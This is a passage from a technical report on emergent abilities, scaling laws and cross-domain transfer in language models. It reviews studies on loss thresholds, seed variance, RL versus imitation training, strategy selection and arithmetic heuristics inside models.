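Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some jumps in performance remain even with continuous metrics, which suggests that the choice of metric doesn't fully explain them. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, tested them on 12 datasets throughout training, and plotted each score against the model's pre-training loss at that moment instead of its size. The three models fell on the same curves, so a small model and a large one with equal loss did about equally well.

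On eight of the datasets, scores rose from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four were exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. Because they are only two kinds of test, the shared threshold is weaker evidence than it would be from four unrelated datasets.

Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability the model gave to the correct option, showed the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each option and the truth, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but this does not support Schaeffer and colleagues, because it stayed at 0.75 or above until the loss reached the threshold. A model with no information about the answer scores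 0.75 if it gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, and 1.5 on average if it gives one option a probability of 1. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that the model has stopped being confident without reason.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size, but one that moves. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with N parameters follows

L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

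where L_∞ is the floor for that amount of data, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. If the ability appears at a loss of η, the model needs at least

N = N₀ × (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Take invented values of 100 million for N₀, 0.3 for α and 2.2 for η. If the data are plentiful enough that L_∞ is 1.7, the ability appears at about 1 billion parameters. If scarcer data raise L_∞ to 2.0, it appears at about 21 billion, and if L_∞ is 2.2 or more, no model of any size will have it. This may be part of the reason why MMLU scores left chance at such different sizes in GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla.

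Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. The value of 2.2 applies only to their own setup, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

Some thresholds are properties of the network itself. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever metric is used. That minimum rises with the difficulty of the problem. But the problem is purpose-built, and depth is only one component of model size.

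### Models of the same size that succeed or fail

Most graphs of emergence show a single training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. Training also involves chance, since a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from 200 seeds at each size. They trained on sequences of up to 35 digits and tested on 40 digits.

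Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when the team varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when it varied width. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use. Beyond these sizes, runs of the same size often formed two groups, one that handled the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew.

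A hypothetical example shows how this produces a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 80 and a failed one scores 0, and the share of successful runs at five increasing sizes is 5%, 20%, 45%, 70% and 95%. The average score rises steadily, from 4 to 16, 36, 56 and 76, but the median run scores 0, 0, 0, 80 and 80. A researcher who trains one model at each size is most likely to find a threshold between the third and fourth sizes, though another researcher using different seeds may find it elsewhere. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues found one seed that produced a sharp jump and another that produced a nearly straight line.

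The split persisted when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the metric does not fully explain it here either. The ordinary training loss of their language models, however, formed a single smooth cluster, which helps explain how the smooth laws of the previous section can coexist with erratic results on particular tasks.

They found the same split on MMLU with two Qwen models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training many such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they randomised the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the smaller model never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Every copy of the larger model scored around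 25% or above. When the team raised the share of exam questions above 20%, every copy of the smaller model did too, so more relevant data had the same effect as more parameters.

Their third experiment tested a heuristic directly by training models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules equally well. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "the dog that can bark will sleep", the correct rule gives "will the dog that can bark sleep?" and the crude rule gives "can the dog that bark will sleep?". Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so they followed neither rule consistently. The extra layers in six-layer models made them more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had settled on the crude rule.

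All these models are small, and retraining the top of a finished network is only a rough substitute for training it from scratch. A follow-up, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), avoided that shortcut by examining ten full training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned to attend to the specific words a task depends on. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain.

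### Adding up many small thresholds

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way for the smooth-law view and the threshold view both to be right. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) sets out their three assumptions:

1. What a network learns comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, which can be thought of as separate skills. A network either has a skill or lacks it.
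2. Networks learn the most useful skills first.
3. The frequency with which text calls for a skill falls as a power law down the list, so there are a few very common skills and a long tail of rare ones.

A larger model has room for more skills, so it can learn rarer ones. Each new skill removes the errors on text that requires it. Because each new skill is rarer than the last, it lowers the total loss by less, and the total follows a power law.

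Suppose, for example, that each piece of text needs only one skill, and that skill k is needed in a fraction 1/(k × (k + 1)) of all text. Skill 1 is needed in half the text, skill 2 in a sixth, skill 3 in a twelfth, and so on. Let the loss be 1 where the model lacks the skill it needs and 0 elsewhere. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of 1/(n + 1).

| Skills learned | Loss | Task that needs skill 30 | Task that needs skill 100 | Test with one question for each of skills 1 to 100 |
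|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.100 | fails | fails | 9% |
| 19 | 0.050 | fails | fails | 19% |
| 39 | 0.025 | succeeds | fails | 39% |
| 79 | 0.013 | succeeds | fails | 79% |
| 159 | 0.006 | succeeds | succeeds | 100% |

The loss halves at every row, as a scaling law would predict, and a broad test improves steadily too. But each narrow task goes from failure to success in one step. That step is too small to see in the loss curve, since skill 100 accounts for only about 0.0001 of the loss. The example also reproduces the main result of Du and colleagues, because the task that needs skill 30 becomes possible when the loss reaches 1/31, or about 0.032, whether the model got there through more parameters or more training.

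The evidence for the model is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its predictions on toy datasets built to have separate skills. For real language models, they used gradients (the direction in which each example would change the weights) to sort behaviour into skills automatically. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow a power law whose exponent matches the observed scaling law. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

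Zhao and colleagues often found different skills in two runs of the same size on the same data, which would not happen if models learned skills in a strictly fixed order. The assumption about order probably holds only on average, with rare skills appearing earlier in some runs than in others.

### Forecasting across a threshold

Results from below a threshold are a poor guide to results above it. In the invented task P, for example, the scores of the three small models showed no sign of the jump at the fourth. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, call this a structural break, meaning that the function that fits one part of the curve does not fit the rest.

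Forecasts can even get the direction wrong. Someone who had seen only the three smaller FLAN models would have concluded that instruction tuning hurts performance, and might have abandoned it. Something similar happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Wei, Tay and colleagues recount that PaLM, with the same general kind of architecture, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

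How well a forecaster can predict the jump depends on what causes it. If the cause is a harsh metric, the forecaster can predict the per-step success rate and calculate the task score from that. In the ten-step example, a developer who correctly predicts 0.99 per step will also correctly predict 0.90 on the task.

If the threshold is a level of loss, a developer can look for it by training a small model for a long time on the same data. The 1.5-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models of Du and colleagues both fell below a loss of 2.2, so the smaller model could have shown roughly where the larger one would begin to improve. The method fails for any ability whose threshold is below the lowest loss the small model can reach.

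If chance decides which runs succeed, several small runs are more informative than one. In the invented example with five sizes, a single run at the second size would probably score zero, but about four out of twenty runs would succeed, and the rising share of successes could be extrapolated to larger sizes. The forecast would then be a probability, which is less useful to a developer who can afford only one large run, particularly when the probability is near one half. In the same example, the spread between runs is greatest at the middle size and shrinks once nearly all runs succeed. Reading (c), the claim that larger models are easier to forecast, would therefore hold well above the threshold but fail as models approach it from below.

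## The case that transfer depends on the task, the training data and the base model

The smooth-law and threshold views both tie transfer to model size, while the third view is that there is no general law. The main evidence for the third view comes from experiments on reasoning, in which researchers train a language model (the base model) to solve problems in one domain and then test it in others. The training domain is usually mathematics, because a program can check the answers. In these experiments, performance has improved on some tasks and worsened on others at a single model size.

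### Rewarded attempts and copied solutions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning (RL), with a reward for each correct final answer. Two others learned by imitating correct worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One was trained on solutions from the larger model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the other on solutions from its ordinary mode.

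The team then gave every copy four tests in each of three groups. "Other reasoning" covers science, coding, planning and medical questions. "Non-reasoning" covers tasks such as answering questions about a conversation or following formatting instructions. The percentages below are averages of the published scores on each test.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
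| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of thinking mode | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation of ordinary mode | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the change divided by the original score, so a rise from 40 to 50 counts as 25%. An index of 50 means that the other tests improved half as much as mathematics, and a negative index means that they got worse. The training method mattered mostly on non-reasoning tasks, where the index was 29 for RL and −41 for imitation of the thinking mode. On other reasoning tasks, the paper's formula and published scores give about 84 for RL and 86 for imitation, although the paper reports 79.6 and 68.6.

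The index is unstable when mathematics hardly improves, because it divides by the relative gain in mathematics. The copy that imitated the ordinary mode gained only about 18% in mathematics, and its index is 741.5 for other reasoning and −250.2 for non-reasoning. Its score on a single planning test, ACPBench, also rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of almost 550%. Anyone who fitted a curve to this index across model sizes would have trouble telling changes in transfer from changes in the mathematics gain.

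Some of the losses from imitation probably have more to do with the form of the answers than with lost knowledge. In HaluEval, a model must reply yes or no to whether an answer contains false information, so guessing should score about 50%. The two imitation models scored 2.3% and 3.3%, which suggests that they mostly failed to reply yes or no.

A comparison of word choices supports this. Huan and colleagues asked both models to write a resignation email to a boss, then counted the tokens whose rank had shifted from the base model's. The RL model's email had 14 such tokens, and the imitation model's answer had 158, including many instances of "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". Stopping to reconsider is a useful heuristic in long calculations, and the imitation model had transferred it to a task that required no calculation.

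They also calculated the index for more than 20 published models of various sizes. The RL-trained models consistently scored higher than the imitation-trained ones, and no other factor, including size, was as consistently related to the score. The models also differ in their training data and base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Imitation can spread a much worse heuristic. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Every statement in the training data was false. The model recognised 27% of a separate set of 347 true theorems as true before training and none after imitation, as if it had learned that every statement is false. The same thing happened in all four training runs and in Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family.

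They then continued the training with RL. When they rewarded only fully valid counterexamples, recognition of true theorems rose to 65%. When they also gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, recognition reached only 34%. Both versions found counterexamples to 50% of the false statements in the main test, so two models can do equally well on the source task and transfer very differently. However, the 347 theorems are all true, so a model also scores higher if it just becomes more likely to call any statement true.

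### Four domains and one small model

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same RL method on different subjects, each time using 5,000 problems from a single domain, either mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. In the logic problems, each islander either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out who is which. The table gives the change in accuracy over training, in percentage points. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

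| Training domain | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by about 20 points whichever domain the model trained on, but logic and puzzle scores rose a lot only when the model trained on them directly. Training on logic problems improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, whereas training on mathematics problems improved logic only a little.

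The model's low starting score casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' reading of the GPQA column as moderate transfer to science. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, but the model started at about 10%. It scored 19.6% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic. Both scores are still below guessing, so the gains could come entirely from learning to give an answer in the right form. Only training on science (36.9%) or puzzles (29.2%) took the model above 25%.

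They suggest that mathematics improved because the model had already seen a great deal of it in pre-training, and RL on any subject brings this ability out. Logic and puzzles were rarer in pre-training, so there was less to bring out. If they are right, the gain in mathematics owes little to the particular rules of thumb learned from puzzles. They did not test this explanation, and they say they can't separate the effects of pre-training data from those of shared knowledge or the training procedure.

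Even the order of training made a difference. In a separate final evaluation, a model trained only on mathematics scored 82.8% in mathematics, and one trained only on science scored 38.3% in science. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. Reversing the order gave 77.8% and 25.4%, so the later mathematics training lowered the science score by about 13 points.

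The differences grew with three domains. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average of 70.0%, while the reverse order gave 56.3%. Mixing all three from the start gave the best average, 71.9%, although it was slightly worse for mathematics than training on mathematics alone. The two sequences used the same base model and datasets, so a formula that contains only model size and the amount of data would predict the same result for both, despite the difference of almost 14 points.

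### One set of problems and two base models

The most direct evidence that the base model matters comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT by RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, which they took from the dataset of Huan and colleagues. They then ran 18 tests, four in mathematics and 14 in other areas. These are some of the scores, in percent:

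| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
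| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions about a conversation) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. A couple of these changes are smaller than a point, but others are large. Training on mathematics made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Both models did somewhat worse on two tests of whether they refuse harmful requests.

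The two models differ in more than their family, because Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen3-14B-Base had not. This may explain much of Qwen's improvement on CoQA, since its final score was close to Gemma's starting score. Qwen probably had to learn how to answer a question at all, which Gemma could already do.

Changing the training data also changed the results. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, its CodeContests score rose to 30.2 instead of 23.6, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, rose to 46.2 instead of 33.1. But its ToolUse score fell slightly further, to 20.6.

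Imitation again harmed performance more. Both models trained on 40,000 worked solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on ten and better on four. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the solutions suited Qwen better because they came from a Qwen model.

Their results also disagree with those of Huan and colleagues, despite the same base model and nearly the same problems. RL raised Qwen's IFEval and HaluEval scores slightly in the earlier experiment and lowered both by more than six points in the later one. On AIME 2024, RL scored slightly higher than imitation in the earlier experiment (55.7 to 52.0) and much lower in the later one (33.1 to 63.0). Even before RL or imitation training, the base model scored 10.7 on ACPBench in one experiment and 54.3 in the other. Differences in training settings and testing procedure presumably explain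 these disagreements. If so, the direction of transfer can depend on details that few people would think to include in a scaling law.

### Changes in strategy

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions before and after RL training on mathematics. They took 240 questions from six tests and collected 16 answers per question from each version. A language model then sorted the answers by strategy, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic mistakes. For example, searching through every case and simplifying the problem algebraically counted as different strategies.

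The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the drop. One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given number of positions apart in a list. Of 16 answers before training, eight used binary search (repeatedly halving a sorted list), six compared every pair, and two used a third method. After training, all 16 used binary search.

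However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, but 11 of the 16 answers after training used binary search. These results don't show that RL invented new strategies, because if the base model used a strategy 5% of the time, a sample of 16 answers would miss it about 44% of the time.

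A larger sample gives a better idea of what a model can already do. Cheng and colleagues let the models try each question up to 1,024 times and counted how many questions they solved at least once. BoxNet, a set of 100 planning problems about moving coloured boxes to their targets, gave the most interesting result:

| Model | Success on a single attempt | Questions solved at least once in 1,024 attempts |
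|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 3.8% | 34 |
| Qwen after training | 9.9% | 51 |
| Gemma before training | 9.1% | 16 |
| Gemma after training | 7.3% | 30 |

Training on mathematics nearly doubled the number of planning problems that Gemma could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts, but made it less likely to succeed on a single attempt. It gained 1,011 correct answers on 14 newly solved problems and lost 2,819 on the 16 it could already solve. Whether transfer appears positive or negative therefore depends on how many attempts researchers measure.

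More often, the trained models did better than their base models when given one attempt per question, but worse when given 1,024. Qwen's success rate on a single attempt at AIME 2024 more than doubled, but the number of questions it solved at least once fell from 27 of 30 to 25. This drop is weak evidence because it comes from two questions, one of which the base model had answered correctly only three times and the other only once.

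### A model of strategy selection

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL rewards any strategy that leads to correct answers, which makes that strategy more likely on the training problems. The change then spreads to other problems according to how similarly the language model internally represents them and the training problems.

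They measure similarity as an overlap, c, between a target problem and a training problem. If training quadruples the ratio of one strategy's probability to another's on the training problem, it multiplies that ratio on the target problem by 4^c. With an overlap of 0.5 the target ratio doubles, and with an overlap of zero it stays the same.

If training continues until the preferences settle, with almost no penalty for moving away from the base model, only the strategies with the most support from the training problems survive. Similar problems count for more in this total. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on the target is then

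chance after training = P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

where P is the base model's original probability, "favoured" means that a strategy has the most support from training, and "works" means that it can solve the target. RL removes the other strategies and leaves the relative odds of the favoured ones unchanged.

Suppose a base model chooses strategy A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and training favours A and B equally. The formula divides the probabilities of A and B by their sum, 0.9.

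| Strategies that work on the target | Chance before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| B only | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| B or C | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| C only | 0.10 | 0 |

One round of training therefore helps with some targets and hurts with others. Training has removed C, so a target that B or C can solve becomes harder, and a target that only C can solve becomes impossible.

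The formula can also explain why two base models move in opposite directions. In one example, B and C can each solve the target, and a new strategy, D, never works. One base model chooses A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. Another chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Both start with a 0.40 chance of choosing a strategy that works. If training favours A and B in both, the chance rises to 0.50 in the first model and falls to 0.25 in the second, a difference that could not be predicted from their equal scores before training.

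Imitation strengthens only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated, whereas RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems. Imitation therefore usually preserves a narrower set of strategies, which depends on the teacher. This fits the heavier losses from imitation, and perhaps also Gemma's trouble with solutions from a Qwen model.

Real training stops well before the preferences settle, so none should fall all the way to zero. Still, something close to that happened on one programming problem, which asked for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list. Qwen originally solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first. After training on mathematics and code, it failed every time because all its programs were too slow.

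The model has a fixed list of strategies, so it can't represent the discovery of a new one. Cheng and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because RL can make a very rare strategy common. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. The base model may already have been able to solve the problem occasionally, since a model with a success rate of up to about 0.3% could plausibly fail 1,024 times in a row.

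They used the model to interpret results they already had and did not forecast which tests would improve. Some results can also be explained without a change of strategy. In one ToolUse failure, the trained Qwen made the correct call but kept writing, inventing further exchanges and repeating the call, so its answer was marked wrong.

The formula does not include model size. A larger base model would transfer heuristics differently only if it began with different preferences among strategies or differed in which problems it represented as similar. Both may change with size, but the theory does not require them to change smoothly or in a helpful direction.

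### Forecasting from earlier in the same run

Cheng and colleagues did find some regularity when they varied the amount of computation spent on RL instead of model size. They fitted two curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation C:

- Log-linear: score = base score + b × ln(C / C_ref)
- Log-sigmoid: score = base score + (ceiling − base score) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

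On the log-linear curve, every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. For AIME 2024, the gain was about 3.9 points with mathematics alone and 6.6 with mathematics and code. The log-sigmoid curve instead levels off towards a ceiling.

The forecasts held up well to step 350 for mathematics and for the average over five tests. They were less reliable for coding and planning, the areas that would test forecasts of transfer. Scores in those areas were also noisier over the first 200 steps, where the curves had an r² of roughly 0.85 to 0.93, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on the mathematics tests.

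The two curves were often almost identical up to step 200, so it was hard to choose between them by fit. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the run that included code levelled off, as the log-sigmoid curve predicted. The log-linear curve would have overestimated the second run by a growing margin.

The estimated ceilings were even less reliable. For the run with code, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 48.5% when the team measured computation in processor hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. For the run on mathematics alone, the estimated ceiling was 100%, although the model had reached about 35% on the test. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating such values as limits on long-run performance. Their theory supports both curves only as approximations over a limited range, and it assumes that transfer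 is positive.

### The teacher's origin

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades them token by token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. The method resembles RL in that the student learns from its own answers, and imitation in that it learns to behave like the teacher.

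Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that the teacher's origin affected transfer more than the domain of the training problems. They call a teacher "same-origin" if it and the student come from the same earlier model, and "cross-origin" otherwise. With a same-origin teacher, students trained only on mathematics problems came close to the teacher's level in programming, as did students trained on programming problems. Training on programming or science problems also brought students close to the teacher's level in mathematics. With a cross-origin teacher, students improved mainly in the domain they trained on.

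A stronger teacher can produce a weaker student. The cross-origin teacher Light-R1-14B was clearly better at mathematics than the same-origin teacher Polaris-7B, but a 7-billion-parameter student ended up much weaker when trained with Light-R1-14B than with Polaris-7B. Teacher size may have contributed, because in these comparisons the same-origin teacher had as many parameters as the student and the cross-origin teacher had more.

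The difficulty of the problems barely mattered. Students learned about as much from problems the teacher never solved in four attempts as from problems it always solved. Li and colleagues conclude that students pick up the teacher's way of reasoning, which this report would call its heuristics, rather than its answers to particular problems.

The student also acquires its teacher's weaknesses. One same-origin teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was good at mathematics but worse at science than its student. Training with it lowered the student's science score, whether the training problems came from mathematics or science.

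Developers often combine several teachers and send each problem to the specialist in its domain. Li and colleagues found that this does not keep the teachers' effects separate. In one experiment, Light-R1-14B taught mathematics and Polaris-7B taught science and instruction-following. Giving the mathematics teacher a larger share of the problems made the student worse at mathematics, the opposite of what one would predict from the number of mathematics problems. Polaris-7B was also strong in mathematics and, as a same-origin teacher, passed that ability on through problems from other subjects.

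### Model size in these experiments

None of these experiments shows how transfer between domains changes with model size when everything else stays the same.

| Study | Models trained or tested | Does model size vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, controlled experiment | Qwen3-14B | No |
| Huan and colleagues, published models | More than 20 | Yes, but so do the base model, data and training method |
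| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B | No, there is one size per family |
| Li and colleagues | Students mainly of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | Yes, but with different teachers, and not as a test of scaling |
| Zouak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B | No |

Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen on mathematics by RL, and Cheng and colleagues did the same with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, but the two teams used different problems, different numbers of problems and different testing procedures. Comparing the two models could therefore be misleading, especially since Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues disagree even about the same base model.

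These experiments therefore count more against a universal scaling law than against a narrower one. Qwen and Gemma are almost the same size, so a formula based only on model size could not predict gains for one and losses for the other. But transfer might still grow regularly with model size within one family if the training problems, method and target task are fixed, as Hernandez and colleagues found for Python.

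The obvious test is to give several sizes of one model family the same reasoning training and measure their performance in other domains. According to Cheng and colleagues, a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues varied model size in RL on mathematics and found a scaling law, but evaluated the models only on problems like those they had trained on.

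## Whether models learn rules of thumb or general procedures

Whether training on mathematics should help a model with planning depends on what the model learned. A general procedure, such as adding numbers column by column, works on any input of the right form, so it should carry over to new domains that call for it. A rule tied to surface features should fail when those features change. For example, a model might learn to add whenever a word problem contains "altogether", a rule that fails when a problem uses the word differently.

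Each of the three views fits a different account of what models learn. If larger models gradually replace narrow rules with broader ones, transfer could grow smoothly. If a general procedure replaces the narrow rules at a certain size, there would be a threshold. If models of every size rely on narrow rules, transfer would depend on which rules they happened to learn from the training data, as the third view holds. A loss curve alone can't show which account is right, because many narrow skills can add up to a smooth curve, as in the quanta model of Michaud and colleagues. Researchers therefore examine the inner workings of models, or change the task and see where the models fail.

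### How Llama 3 subtracts 68 from 226

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the internal workings of four language models, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and analysed only those the model got right.

To find the parts that mattered, they ran the model on 226 − 68 but replaced the output of one component with what it had produced for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this moved the model's preference from 158 towards 38, the component was important. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the problem, and the later layers produce the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. (A neuron is a single unit of the network that is more active for some inputs than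 for others.)

The team then plotted how active each neuron was for every pair of numbers. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. Another responds to answers that are multiples of 8. A third responds when a number is subtracted from itself, and it makes 0 a more likely answer. In total, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one simple rule of this kind.

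No single rule is enough to give the answer. The table shows how three rules together could single out 158. The first belongs to the neuron just described, and the other two are invented examples of kinds the team found.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 4 when divided by 7 | Rules in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
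| 165 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 88 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

No other number satisfies all three rules. The real model combines many more rules of unequal strength, and some fail to activate when they should.

To test whether the rules cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero because other rules still supported the right answer. When the model made mistakes, the relevant rules were usually present, but together they gave the correct number slightly less support.

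The larger Llama also relied on a collection of rules. The team suspects that its collection is more developed, and the accuracy figures partly agree:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |

The larger Llama, with nearly nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, was much better at multiplication but worse at division. The performance gap between the two Llamas is much smaller than the gap between Pythia and the smaller Llama, which are almost the same size. Something other than size, presumably training, accounts for most of that difference. Pythia's division score overstates its ability, because the problems ignore remainders and half of them have the answer 0.

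These models may rely unusually heavily on rules of thumb. Llama 3 represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, whereas column subtraction needs separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues say models that process one digit at a time might work differently. The models also had to answer without written working, and a model that writes out each step can follow the column method even if its neurons rely on rules of thumb for the individual steps.

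### A narrow rule with many uses

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. If so, the human procedure transferred to the model's explanations but not to its internal calculations.

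The last-digit rule is also useful outside explicit sums. The feature (a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active on a table of astronomical observations, where a period starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes, so the next entry should be 45. It is also active on a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960, where adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

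The rule covers only one pair of digits, yet the model applies it in texts that look nothing like arithmetic problems, which complicates the contrast between narrow rules and general procedures. Other parts of the network must first detect that the text requires addition and select the numbers to add. How far a heuristic transfers can therefore depend as much on those parts as on the heuristic itself.

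### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can predict its training data almost perfectly without learning the law that generated it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an r² above 0.9999. Kepler's ellipses also predict orbits very well, but Newton's law goes further because it gives the force between two bodies:

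F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

To find out which kind of knowledge the model had, the team built a test called an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose the facts that a model with the right theory would use. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
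2. Make up many small datasets in which the output depends only on those facts.
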